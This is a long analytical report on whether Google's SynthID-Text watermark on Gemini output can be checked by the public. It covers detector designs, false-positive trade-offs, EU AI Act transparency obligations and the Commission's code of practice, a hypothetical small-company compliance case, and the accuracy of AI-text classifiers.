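Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that some AI text detectors had led to students being falsely accused of cheating. It also quotes Kohli as saying that Google's text watermark had "very high accuracy" but was "not 100% foolproof". A public checker would give mistaken results to many people who know little about error rates.

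A strict threshold is the obvious safeguard against false positives. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) suggests that services with heavy traffic may want to flag fewer than one human text in a million. According to Rijo, Google says that people make a million verification requests a day with its existing tools. If a text checker were as popular and nearly all the texts were unmarked, a 1% false positive rate would produce almost 10,000 wrong flags a day, and a rate of one in a million would produce about one. But a detector that catches 90% of marked texts at the 1% rate would catch only about 13% at the one-in-a-million rate, unless the texts were longer.

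The checker could also return "uncertain" for intermediate scores, as the abstaining version described by Dathathri and colleagues does. This would stop people from reading a weak score as proof either way, but adding a third answer would give an attacker slightly more information. Google's media portal returns only "detected" or "not detected".

Neither safeguard helps when the detector correctly flags a text but the accusation is still unfair, for instance when a student wrote an essay and only had Gemini translate it. A public checker would need to show a warning beside every result, like Anthropic's that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive".

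Keeping the watermark detector closed does not prevent false accusations, because teachers who cannot check for a watermark can still use a commercial classifier, a kind of tool that Axios described as generally inaccurate. A watermark test with a known false positive rate would be fairer to students than a guess based on style. But people might trust a result from Google more than one from a small company, so each wrong flag could do more harm. On balance, the risk of false accusations is a good reason for strict settings and a minimum text length, but a weak reason to keep the detector closed.

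### Publishing the key

Anyone who has the SynthID-Text key can add the watermark to text as well as detect it. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) warn that if a company published such a key, enough forgeries would make its detector useless. The company could also no longer disown a text by showing that it lacked the watermark.

This is a decisive argument against publishing Gemini's key, but Google could still offer a public checker that runs the detector on its own computers and returns only the result.

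Hosting still leaves two problems, which Fairoze and colleagues also describe. The first is privacy. A patient who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical record may not want to send it to an AI company. Google could delete the text after each check, as it does with files on the portal, but the patient would still have to trust the company. The second is a conflict of interest. If someone sues a company over a harmful text, the company should not be the only one able to test whether its model wrote it.

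*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) offers a partial answer to the second problem. The company would attach a cryptographic proof, called a zero-knowledge proof, to each result, so that outsiders could verify that it had run the detector honestly without learning the key. Duan and colleagues built versions for three watermarking schemes and report that the proofs did not make detection worse. A court would still need to know how often the detector makes mistakes, which the proofs cannot show.

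### Designs between closed and open

**A hosted query service** is the closest equivalent of the media portal. *DHMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark with public keys, criticises this arrangement for centralising verification, because outsiders must rely on the company for results. But Google already has the detector, the portal and the rules of use. If it applied those rules to text, refused short passages and returned verdicts without scores, a text checker would meet the objections above about as well as the image checker does. The available evidence supports offering a text checker, provided Google first measures and publishes the detector's error rates on Gemini text.

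**Access for verified experts** is Anthropic's current approach, and the EU's code of practice also provides for it. Organisations apply through a form to use Claude's text detector, and Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time. It already has a free public checker for the Content Credentials in Claude's files, so it too is more open with files than with text. Restricting access keeps the number of queries low, and the people who see the results are more likely to understand them. But an accused student or the recipient of a suspicious email would have to find an approved organisation willing to help, and Anthropic decides which applicants may check its claims.

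Google may once have been closer to this model. Puccetti writes that in August 2025 an API for recognising Gemini text was available through a waitlist. This may refer to the portal, which had a waitlist at the time and where Google had promised text detection.

**A searchable log** of everything the company's models write needs no watermark. The software reports a match if a submitted passage is similar enough to a saved text. Puccetti rates logging as slightly more resistant to editing than watermarking, since a reworded passage may still closely resemble the original, but warns that saving all output conflicts with users' right under EU data protection law to have their data deleted. If the search were open to everyone, a stranger who guessed roughly what someone had asked a chatbot to write could also use it to confirm the guess.

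Milis and colleagues propose **a split key**. The company's software marks each token with one of two keys, chosen at random. The company releases a detector for the first key and keeps the second key secret. Other platforms could then build the public detector into their own products without asking the company to check each text. The company can still test a disputed text with both keys. In genuine output the two signals should be about equally strong, so a large difference suggests that someone has used the public detector to tamper with the text.

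The method also works with SynthID-Text, which the team tested with 30 tournament rounds. But it weakens the mark because each key covers only half the tokens. With a simple average score, the public detector would need about four times as much text as the detector for an undivided mark, and the company would need about twice as much even with both keys. The team's own results show some of this weakening. With Gumbel sampling, rewording the text without using a detector removed 70% of marks made with one key and 82% of those made with two.

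The split also protects the company better than the public. When attackers could see the public half's token scores and knew about the company's second test, their best forgeries fooled the public detector almost every time, while the company's tests caught more than half of them. When the public detector gave only yes-or-no answers, attackers trying to remove the mark did little better than those with no detector. A split key is therefore safest when the public detector runs as a hosted service, but hosting gives up much of the independence that makes the idea attractive.

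### A mark that anyone can check

Fairoze and colleagues avoid the shared key altogether. Their scheme uses a digital signature, the technology that lets a browser confirm that a website is genuine. The company has a private key that can create signatures and publishes a second key that can only verify them. The scheme hides a signature in the text as follows:

1. The model writes a short block of text in the usual way. In the experiments, a block was 16 or 32 characters long.
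2. The software runs the block through a hash function and signs the result with the private key. The signature has 328 bits, or 360 with the extra bits that allow for error correction. The software then scrambles these bits so that they look random.
3. The model drafts the next block, and the software hashes the draft. If the hash matches the next bit or two of the signature, the block stays. Otherwise, the model tries again. A draft matches two bits by chance a quarter of the time, so a block that carries two bits takes four drafts on average.
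4. The model continues until the text holds the whole signature. Where the wording allows no real choice, the software accepts the closest draft, and the error correction later repairs the wrong bits. The experiments allowed two such errors.
5. Anyone with the public key can check the text. Their software treats one block as the signed block, recovers the signature from the blocks after it, and verifies that the two belong together. If they don't, it moves along the text and tries again.

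The check needs neither the company's help nor its language model, so the patient could test the medical summary at home and the court could run its own test. False positives practically never happen, because a person cannot write a valid signature by accident. Forgers cannot create a new signature without the private key, but they could copy a whole signed passage into another document. A positive result therefore proves where the signed passage came from, but not where the text around it came from.

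To test whether the scheme harmed the writing, Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, grade 250 texts for each setting. They found no significant difference from unmarked text. When the software had the signature's starting point, it checked a text in about a hundredth of a second.

The main drawback is that the text must be long. Even the most compact version needed more than 1,000 tokens for one signature, and the version with longer blocks needed about 2,000. In the experiments, the software had to stop the model from ending its answer before the signature was complete. A chatbot that gave answers of normal length would leave most of them unmarked.

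The mark is also fragile because a signature either verifies or fails, whereas SynthID-Text loses only some of its signal with each changed word. The bits in each block depend on all the earlier blocks of the same signature, so changing one word near the beginning garbles about half of the bits that follow, far more than the error correction can repair. A longer text can hold several signatures, and detection is guaranteed if an unedited stretch about twice as long as one signature remains, which is over 2,000 tokens with the most compact settings.

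Fairoze and colleagues recommend the scheme for long texts that nobody needs to edit. A company could use it for automatically published reports, but it would not help with emails, homework or social media posts. Other public designs include one that trains separate neural networks to write and detect a mark, but Fairoze and colleagues point out that such methods have no formal guarantee against forgery. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic method is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

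### What the Commission's study concludes

Puccetti's study, which the Commission published in May 2026, compares five methods of marking or detecting AI text. Puccetti works at Italy's National Research Council and wrote the study as an independent expert, so its conclusions are not the Commission's official position. The methods are watermarking, metadata, logging, classifiers that detect AI text without relying on marks, and structural marking, which changes the model's parameters so that its text carries a pattern no matter who runs the model.

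| Method | Detection | Dependence on length | Resistance to editing | How hard the mark or pattern is to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Very high | Mild | Moderate | Takes considerable expertise |
| Structural marking | High | Noticeable | Moderate | Learnable from many examples |
| Metadata | Near perfect | None | None | Unlearnable without secret information |
| Logging | Very high | Mild | High | Takes considerable expertise |
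| Detection without marks | High | Noticeable | Moderate | Learnable from many examples |

The ratings are one expert's judgement of the research, and some are generous. For watermarking, "very high" means the method catches most AI text while rarely flagging human writing. SynthID-Text did not achieve this in the Pennsylvania tests at low temperature. The near-perfect rating for metadata assumes the metadata is still attached, which it normally isn't in copied text.

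Puccetti concludes that no single method meets all the requirements of the AI Act. When a watermark survives editing, someone can change what a text says while the watermark still points to the company. Signed metadata prevents this but is easy to lose. Using both helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, since the metadata can be lost while the watermark remains.

The study therefore recommends different methods for different uses. General chatbots could combine watermarks with metadata, and add logging or classifiers if needed. Narrower products, such as customer assistants, could rely mainly on watermarks, while sensitive documents such as medical reports could use metadata. For open models, Puccetti suggests structural marking, because users can switch off a watermark that the surrounding software adds.

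Puccetti finds that every method could be made easy enough for people to use, but none would work across companies without an agreement between them. One proposal is for a trusted authority to run a central verifier with a public page where anyone could submit a text. The verifier would first look for valid metadata and, if there was none, send the text to each participating company's detector. Alternatively, several trusted third parties could run such services, with fewer common standards for the companies to follow.

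With a central verifier, the landlord would not have to guess which company's model might have written the tenant's email. The companies could keep their keys, and the authority could set common rules for query limits and unclear results. But participation would be voluntary, so the verifier could check for Gemini's watermark only if Google agreed to answer its queries.

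## What does the law require of marks and detectors for text?

Google would be free to stay out of a central verifier, but EU law already requires it to make its AI-written text detectable. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers of generative AI systems must mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work with other companies' systems), but only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

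A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. Google is the provider of the Gemini app. A company that builds its own product on another company's model is a downstream provider and has the same duty for that product.

Article 50(4) is a separate rule on visible labels. It requires organisations that use AI systems professionally to disclose deepfakes, and to disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule for text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Article 50(2) has no such exception, so the provider must mark the text even if an editor later reviews it.

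Two documents explain what this means in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026, give the Commission's reading of Article 50. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, appeared on 10 June 2026 and sets out measures that companies can sign up to. Six independent experts led the drafting. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page of the same title, the code is voluntary and adds no obligations to the Act.

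### Which text needs a mark

Article 50(2) covers most prose that a chatbot writes. The guidelines leave out single words, image captions, source code and messages between machines that no human reads. They also leave out AI translations of existing text and standard editing, such as correcting grammar. Summaries need a mark, and so do paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning of the original.

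Because a model's watermark also ends up in its translations, a detector may flag text that the law does not require anyone to mark.

A provider may leave AI-generated game content unmarked if the system generates it live, the player consumes it at once, nobody records it, marking is not technically feasible, and the player knows that AI made it. Short lines of dialogue might qualify, which could have helped the developer on Google's forum.

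### Why marking alone is not enough

According to point 54 of the guidelines, Article 50(2) is meant to let people tell AI content from other content and verify where it came from. The beneficiaries listed in point 55 include everyone likely to come across the content, as well as regulators, researchers, journalists and online platforms.

The Commission concludes that marking and detection are separate duties. The provider should make sure that a matching means of detection is available for every kind of mark. Marking without it "will not suffice", according to point 70. Under point 75, the provider must make detection available to "the persons potentially exposed to the content", and the result should be readable by humans. On this reading, a company that watermarks its text but keeps the only detector to itself does not comply.

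Google had argued the opposite in its response to the code's second draft. It said that Article 50(2) requires output to be detectable but does not oblige providers to offer detection tools, and it wanted the code to drop the requirement to offer them or make it voluntary. It also warned that public detectors help attackers probe marks and get around them. In the response, which is in the German parliament's lobby register, Google does not single out Gemini's text detector, but the objection would apply to it.

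Google made a narrower argument about Article 50(5), which requires providers to give people the relevant information no later than their first exposure to the content. Google said this cannot refer to a detector's result, because people have to see a text before they can check it. The Commission avoids this problem in point 77 by defining first exposure as the moment when someone wants to verify the content and opens the detector. That reading is strained, and Google's objection has some merit.

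The Commission has the better argument on the main question. The Act requires output to be detectable as well as marked, and the second requirement does little for the people the law is meant to inform if only the provider can detect the mark. Still, the word "detectable" leaves open who must be able to detect the mark, and no court has yet ruled on it.

### Relying on another company's mark and detector

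Under point 74, companies may rely on a mark that their model supplier applies, but they remain responsible for showing that it complies. Under point 78, a company that relies on someone else's detector must likewise ensure that the detector meets the Act's requirements and gives people clear results.

This arrangement puts the legal duty on the company closest to the customer, while the model supplier may have the only watermark key. In its response, Google stressed that Article 50(2) covers AI systems, not the models inside them. If so, Google must mark text in the Gemini app, which is its own system, but a company that sells a product built on the Gemini API must mark that product's text.

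Google also asked the experts to delete a passage encouraging suppliers to add marks at the model level, calling such techniques experimental and warning of "complacency or over-reliance by downstream entities". A few months later, its staff were telling developers on the forum that text from the API already had a watermark, which encourages them to rely on it. Bontcheva and colleagues kept the encouragement in the final code, but only as a recommendation.

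### How much technical feasibility excuses

In points 80 to 83, the Commission treats a solution as technically feasible if a provider can implement it for the type of content in question with existing technology. Providers do not have to use methods that are still experimental or not yet on the market. But feasibility is an objective test, so a small company cannot argue that a method is infeasible just because its own staff could not build it. Providers must also update their methods as the state of the art improves.

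Limits on feasibility excuse a provider from having a text watermark that survives translation, because no established method offers one. They also excuse a detector that misses many short passages. They are a much weaker excuse for making no detector available at all, since a SynthID-Text detector needs only the key and a little computing, and Anthropic already offers one to selected users.

Until common standards exist, a provider may use its own detector or a shared one, as long as it works with other companies' detectors. The European Commission eventually wants to replace these with a standard detector that covers every provider and ideally runs on people's own devices. A secret-key watermark like SynthID-Text is poorly suited to this, because a detector on everyone's device would have to contain the key or some public part of it.

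### What the code allows for text

The code sets looser requirements for text than for other media, and it distinguishes free-form text from text inside a file, such as a PDF or Word document.

| | Images, video and audio | Text in a file | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks required | Signed metadata and a watermark | Signed metadata and, from 200 tokens, a watermark | A watermark, from 200 tokens |
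| Access to the watermark detector | Everyone who may come across the content | Everyone who may come across the content | May be limited to verified expert users |

The code's distinction between text in a file and free-form text is not always clear. Its glossary puts text in an HTML file in the first category and text shown on a website in the second. Most websites consist of HTML files, so a provider whose system writes web pages could argue for either.

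The 200-token limit comes from the experts' judgement that current methods can mark texts of that length with "at least a basic level of reliability". They expect the limit to fall as methods improve. In the detection tests on open models, results at 200 tokens ranged from poor to very good, depending on how predictable the model's wording was.

Below the limit, free-form text may have no machine-readable mark, because it has no metadata either. This covers a large share of what people might want to check, since product reviews, social media posts and short emails often have fewer than 200 tokens. These texts can still fall under Article 50(2), because the guidelines exclude only much shorter output, such as single words and captions. The code in effect treats marking texts below the limit as technically infeasible.

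### Who counts as a verified expert

Sub-measure 2.1.2 of the code starts from the same principle as the guidelines, that the general public should have access to the detector if they may come across the content. It then allows providers to restrict access to watermark detectors for free-form text, to the extent that these are less reliable and robust and might give misleading results.

In that case, providers must still let verified expert users with a legitimate need use the detector. Bontcheva and colleagues list regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational and research organisations, civil society organisations, and trusted flaggers (organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority from online platforms). The provider may verify applicants and impose safeguards, but must give these groups access free of charge and without a limit on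 the number of requests.

The list does not include downstream providers, but it is only a set of examples, so a company that needs to check its own product could still claim a legitimate need. Elsewhere, the code includes "third-party integrators" among those whom detection should serve. However, the sub-measure does not guarantee such a company access, and a person who receives a suspicious email has an even weaker claim.

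The restriction must also end when more reliable detectors become the state of the art. The code does not set an accuracy level for this. It requires signatories to measure their detectors' error rates on texts of different lengths and kinds, but does not require them to publish the results. A provider can therefore keep the restriction for a long time without outsiders being able to tell whether it is still justified.

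### Does the restriction fit the guidelines?

Point 75 of the guidelines gives people who may come across the content access to detection. The code has an exception for free-form text that lets a provider withhold this access from most of them. The Commission issued the guidelines almost six weeks after the code, but they contain no such exception.

The best defence of the code is that Article 50(2) requires effective and reliable solutions only as far as is technically feasible. If untrained users would often misread a weak detector's results, access to it might not help them tell AI text from human writing. Limiting access to experts could then be the most effective arrangement that current technology allows. The Commission also knew about the exception when it approved the code. The European Commission (2026) reports, on a page updated in November, that it and the AI Board, where the member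 states have seats, assessed the code as adequate.

But the Act's words about feasibility apply to the quality of the technical solutions, not to the basic duty to make output detectable. Safeguards such as a minimum text length and a strict threshold would also prevent many misleading results without denying the public access.

The exception is therefore hard to reconcile with the wording of point 75. A signatory that uses the exception faces little risk from regulators for now, because the European Commission says that authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code. However, the experts state that signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Court of Justice could read the Act more strictly than either document does.

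The exception also applies only to the extent that a detector is unreliable, so it is difficult to justify for long, freely worded essays, where detection can work very well. It lets a provider choose which users get access, but not deny access to everyone.

### The dates

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50(2) applies to systems that enter the EU market from this date |
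| 2 December 2026 | It also applies to systems that were on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories of the code must have made their watermark detectors interoperable |

An amendment to the Act set the later date for existing systems. The deadline depends on when the AI system came onto the market, so two products built on the same Gemini model can have different deadlines. Nobody has to go back and mark output from before 2 August.

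Under the code, companies can meet the February deadline in several ways. They can adopt a common query system that lets one tool check many detectors, put a public signpost in the content showing which detector to use, run a shared detector together, or choose another solution that works equally well. Google's portal already works much like a shared detector for other media. The code makes no exception for text here, though a common query system could still be open only to verified experts.

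### Google's position since 2 December

Google has signed the code's first section, which covers marking and detection, as have Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. When Google announced its decision in July, Massin cautioned that more regulatory complexity, while technical solutions were still evolving, could work against Europe's goals for competitiveness and simplification.

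As a signatory of the code, Google may keep its text detector from the general public under the exception. It must still offer the detector to verified experts and publish how to access detection for each kind of watermark it uses. Google's public pages describe no such access for text. Google may have arranged access privately with regulators or fact-checkers, but if it has not, it falls short of the code. Its forum statement that no public tool exists does not rule out a restricted one.

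In August, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, had published how it would mark Claude's text as the new obligations took effect. The groups that can apply for Anthropic's private preview almost exactly match the code's list of experts.

The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Searches covering the first days after the deadline found no statement from Google or any regulator on text detection.

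Enforcement has barely begun. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), Poland's AI office started work on 28 October as the first fully established national AI enforcement body in the EU. It can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and impose fines. The report adds that common EU technical standards for marking and detailed rules for interoperable detection are still being prepared.

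The Commission's AI Office supervises the Gemini app because Google makes both the app and the model inside it. National authorities supervise most products that other companies build on Gemini. Anyone affected can also file a complaint, so a reader who cannot check a text could ask an authority to look into it.

### A small company with 300-token texts

Suppose a company with ten employees in Belgium sells a tool that writes descriptions of holiday flats. The tool sends each owner's notes to the Gemini API and returns a text of about 300 tokens, which the owner pastes into a booking site. It came onto the market in 2025.

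The company is a provider because it sells the tool under its own name. Article 50(2) applies because the tool's texts do more than correct the owners' notes and the public will read them. The deadline was 2 December. Because the texts are free-form and longer than 200 tokens, the code requires a watermark and a means of detecting it.

A regulator now asks the company how it complies.

| The regulator's question | What the company can show |
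|---|---|
| Does the text come from Gemini? | Yes, from its records of API requests |
| Does Google watermark text from the API? | A staff reply on a forum, with no list of models |
| Does this description have the watermark? | Nothing, because the company has neither the key nor a detector |
| How often does detection work on such texts? | Published tests on other models, with other keys |
| Can someone who reads the description check it? | No |

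The first two answers give the company a reasonable basis for believing that its texts are marked, but they do not show that the mark works in its product. The company may have set a low temperature to keep the descriptions consistent, which would weaken the signal. It may also edit the texts automatically before delivery, or ask Gemini for a fixed format that leaves less choice of words. It cannot measure how any of these decisions affects the mark.

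The last answer raises the most serious legal problem. Under point 78, the company must ensure that the detector it relies on complies with the Act, but Google offers no text detector that the company could send readers to. If Google does offer one to experts, the code's exception might cover the company too, since the code allows companies to rely on a supplier's detector. The company would then need evidence that experts have this access.

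Under the code, a downstream company may use its supplier's documentation and test results in place of its own, which reduces its paperwork if Google cooperates. The company remains responsible for compliance. It does not have to sign the code, and signing would not supply the missing evidence about Gemini's text. But a company that does not sign should explain how its measures compare with the code's, and the European Commission expects authorities to ask it for more information.

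The regulator may be able to find out more than the company can, and the company could first learn from it whether its texts are marked. As a signatory, Google must give market surveillance authorities free and unlimited access to its detection solution. An inspector could run a few hundred of the descriptions through Google's detector and see how many it flags.

It could improve its position in some ways without Google. It could offer the descriptions as PDF files with signed metadata, but the metadata would be lost when an owner pasted the text into the booking site. It could keep a searchable log of its output, though Bontcheva and colleagues do not consider logging sufficient by itself. A visible notice would help readers but would not be a machine-readable watermark.

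Two other options would give the company a mark it can test. It could run an open model with SynthID-Text and its own key, either to write the descriptions or to reword Gemini's drafts. It could then put a detector on its website, but the quality of the text might suffer, and it would have to measure the detector's error rates itself. Or it could switch to a supplier that lets business customers check their own output, as Anthropic does for some.

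These alternatives make it harder for the company to argue that compliance is technically infeasible. It could still argue that replacing its model would cost too much for the small gain in transparency, since the Act takes costs into account. That argument has some merit for holiday flats, but the guidelines explicitly allow exemptions on these grounds only in narrow cases, such as technical documents that stay inside a company.

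The maximum fine for violating Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. If the Belgian company has a turnover of €2 million, it could be fined at most €60,000. Authorities must also weigh factors such as negligence and cooperation, so a company that asked Google for documentation and kept the replies would be in a better position than one that assumed the text was marked.

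### California and China

China's rules cover text but do not require a public detector. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible notices on AI text in many services and hidden labels in file metadata. They only encourage watermarks. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden labels. Text copied out of a file loses its hidden label, so the system depends on the visible notice.

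California's AI Transparency Act, by contrast, requires neither detection tools nor hidden disclosures for text. As amended in October 2025, it takes effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Providers with more than a million monthly users must offer a free public detection tool for images, video and audio, and the duty to embed hidden disclosures covers the same three media. Google's portal also covers only those three, though that may be a coincidence.

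## Does a text mark that the public cannot check serve its purpose?

A text mark can satisfy the law and still be of little use to readers. Whether Gemini's text mark works depends largely on who needs to be able to detect it. A mark can work as a watermark in three senses, and Gemini's does better in some than in others.

| Sense | What it requires | Gemini text in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable with the key | Someone who has the key can find the signal | Very likely for long, freely worded text, but outsiders cannot confirm it |
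| Checkable on request | A trusted party checks texts for other people | Google has announced no such service |
| Publicly checkable | Anyone who comes across a text can check it | No |

Researchers usually call a mark a watermark if someone with the key can read it. The detection rates that Dathathri and colleagues published, for instance, are for a key holder. Gemini's mark is a watermark in this sense, assuming Google's staff are right about where it appears. It is harder to say whether the mark is also provenance marking, which is meant to let people without the key find out where content came from.

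### The argument that the mark fails

The case against the mark has three premises:

1. Provenance marking exists to let people who come across content learn its origin.
2. They can learn it only if they can use a detector.
3. They have no detector for Gemini text.

If all three are true, Gemini's text mark fails as provenance marking, however strong its signal is. Even a perfect detector would not help readers if only Google could use it.

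The premise that readers have no detector is better supported than the premises about purpose and access. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, Google staff say there is no public detector for text from the API, and the public portal does not accept text. Google may have given some experts private access, but that would not help an ordinary reader.

### Uses of a mark that only its owner can read

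When Google announced the portal in May 2025, it said that SynthID was meant to "help minimise misinformation and misattribution", and that it wanted to "inform and empower people" who encounter AI content. The EU guidelines describe the purpose of marking in similar terms.

But a company may also want a mark for its own use. *TextSeal* lists three such uses: monitoring where a model's output ends up, keeping that output out of the training data for new models, and detecting rivals that train on it.

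Filtering training data is the easiest of these. A company that collects text from the web can scan each document with its key and discard those with its own mark. At a 1% false positive rate, the company loses only 1% of the human writing it collected, so it can use a much more lenient threshold than a university could. But the filter misses text from other companies' models.

A company could also use the mark to investigate abuse. If a bank reported a series of scam emails, Google could test whether Gemini had written them. A single email of 50 tokens would often be too short, but 40 differently worded emails from the same campaign would give the detector nearly 2,000 tokens to average. A positive result would point to Gemini but would not identify the customer, so Google would still have to search its records for the account. The European Commission says in its guidelines that companies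 should not process information about who created content in order to mark it, which discourages them from putting a user's identity in the mark.

The third use is tracing distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model to copy its abilities. The student can also learn the teacher's watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models on a larger model's watermarked answers and looking for the mark in their new text. The mark carried over when it depended on very few preceding tokens, but it faded as that number grew. With SynthID-Text, the mark became undetectable before the window reached the four tokens that Google uses. The paper also found that a developer could remove an inherited mark to hide the copying.

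*TextSeal*, a paper from Meta, reports a more encouraging result from a different test. The researchers trained a student model on a larger model's solutions to maths problems, with the solutions watermarked by SynthID-Text using a window of three tokens. They then fed the same solutions back to the student and recorded which token it rated most likely at each step. These predictions clearly favoured tokens with high g-values.

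The two results are compatible, because a student model may have learned the mark on familiar text without reproducing it in new text. But Meta's test requires the marked training texts and access to the student's predictions. Google might be able to use the test on a model that anyone can download, if it knew which Gemini answers the developer had collected. The test would be much harder to use on a rival's hosted model. Since Google's window is longer than the one Meta tested, the trace would probably also be weaker.

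Google has confirmed only the general idea behind these uses. In 2024, Kohli told Axios that developers could use SynthID-Text with their own private keys to identify content from their own models. Google does not appear to have said publicly that it uses Gemini's text mark to filter training data, investigate abuse or trace distillation, and its announcement of the portal mentions none of these uses.

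If Google uses the mark in these ways, it may be well worth having even if nobody else can read it. But it would still not be provenance marking, because none of these uses lets anyone outside the company find out where a text came from. The objection shows that the mark can have a second purpose, but the premise about the purpose of provenance marking still holds.

### Can experts check on the public's behalf?

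Perhaps readers do not need a detector if someone they trust has one. Banknotes work partly this way. Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features* describes the four levels that the European Central Bank created to grade a note's security features. The public can check level 1 features with the naked eye, shops and cashiers use simple devices for level 2, sensors in high-speed sorting machines read level 3, and level 4 requires forensic examination. According to Keesing Technologies, central banks check some features that only they know about. Shoppers benefit from these features without being able to read them, because a central bank can catch counterfeits when notes pass through its machines.

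The comparison with banknotes shows that a secret mark can protect the public, but Gemini's text differs from banknotes in three ways. First, banknotes combine secret features with ones the public can check. The ECB's *The security features of the euro banknotes* describes both the public features and the machine-readable ones for central banks.

Second, banknotes regularly return to an institution that can check them, but an email or product review does not normally pass through Google's detector. Keesing Technologies warns that even banknotes lose some protection when private companies take over sorting, because these companies can read only the level 2 features and may miss counterfeits.

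Third, a banknote without its secret feature is almost certainly fake, whereas a missing mark proves little about where a text came from.

For expert checks to protect readers of AI text, three things would have to exist:

- **A known checker.** Readers would have to know which organisation can test Gemini text and have a reason to trust it. A fact-checking group or a public authority would be more credible than Google in a dispute about Google's own model.
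- **A route for requests.** A reader who receives a suspicious letter would need somewhere to send it, with rules on minimum length, privacy and how long an answer takes.
- **Published results.** The checker would have to report its findings and its error rates, or people who had not sent in a text themselves would learn nothing.

The checker could help the public even without answering individual requests. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Axios that regulators have no way to know how much of the content on large platforms comes from AI, and that watermarks from the biggest providers would make this much easier to find out. A detector can be fairly accurate about a large collection even when it is often wrong about single texts, because its operator can correct for known error rates:

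share marked = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 5% of 100,000 product reviews. The estimated share of marked reviews is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 5.1%. About one flag in five would be wrong, so a flag alone would not justify acting against a reviewer. The estimate for the whole site would still be good, provided the checker had first measured the detector's error rates on reviews of similar length.

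Readers therefore do not need to use a detector themselves if someone else can use it for them and tell them the result. But Google has not named any organisation that does this for Gemini text, so for now the mark still does not serve its purpose.

### Checking today's text later

Marking text now has an advantage even without a public detector, because the watermark lasts as long as the wording does. If Google released a public detector in 2028, people could use it to find the watermark in an essay from 2026.

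Checking an old text for the watermark depends on Google keeping the old keys, the settings and the tokenizer, and on someone keeping an accurate copy of the text. If Google changed its keys over the years, the detector would have to try each one, and every attempt would add to the risk of a false positive. With five keys and a 1% false positive rate for each, almost 5% of unmarked texts would match at least one.

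Google would also have to publish when it started marking each model's text, which it does not do now. Without those dates, nobody could tell whether an old text tested negative because Gemini had not written it or because Google was not yet marking Gemini's text.

Later checks would help courts, historians and researchers, who often study old texts, but would do little for a teacher who has to grade an essay this week. There is also little reason to count on Google opening a detector soon, since the public portal still lacks the text check Google promised in May 2025.

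Because of this objection, the argument's conclusion holds only for the present. As far as the public record shows, Gemini's text mark does not currently work as provenance marking for people outside Google. That could change for existing text without Google altering it.

### What readers lose when they already have classifiers

Readers would lose little by being unable to check the mark if they could tell in another way whether AI wrote a text. They can already use classifiers, and the best of these no longer fit Axios's 2024 description of such tools as generally inaccurate.

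*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on about 36,000 documents, including essays, news, fiction and academic writing. Pangram 4.1, a commercial classifier, caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely and wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Carbon model also caught 97% when simply asked who had written each text, and wrongly flagged one human text. Most of the researchers work at universities, but one is from Pangram and another from Google DeepMind.

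Smaller tests also found few false positives. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), a study of AI-written pages cited by search engines, Pangram and its competitor GPTZero classified all 200 human texts correctly, though that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 1%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as AI.

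Results depend on which classifier is used. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven and gave Pangram a score of 0.982 out of 1, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897. Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text as AI. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero and an older version of Pangram gave different results for 118 of 1,000 news articles. Pangram labeled 108 of these AI-written, while GPTZero labeled them human-written.

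Edited text is much harder for classifiers to detect. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 642 abstracts of published academic articles. Gemini 3 Flash reworded them or wrote new ones, and the results were then run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to get it past classifiers. The table shows the share of texts that each classifier flagged.

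| Text | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
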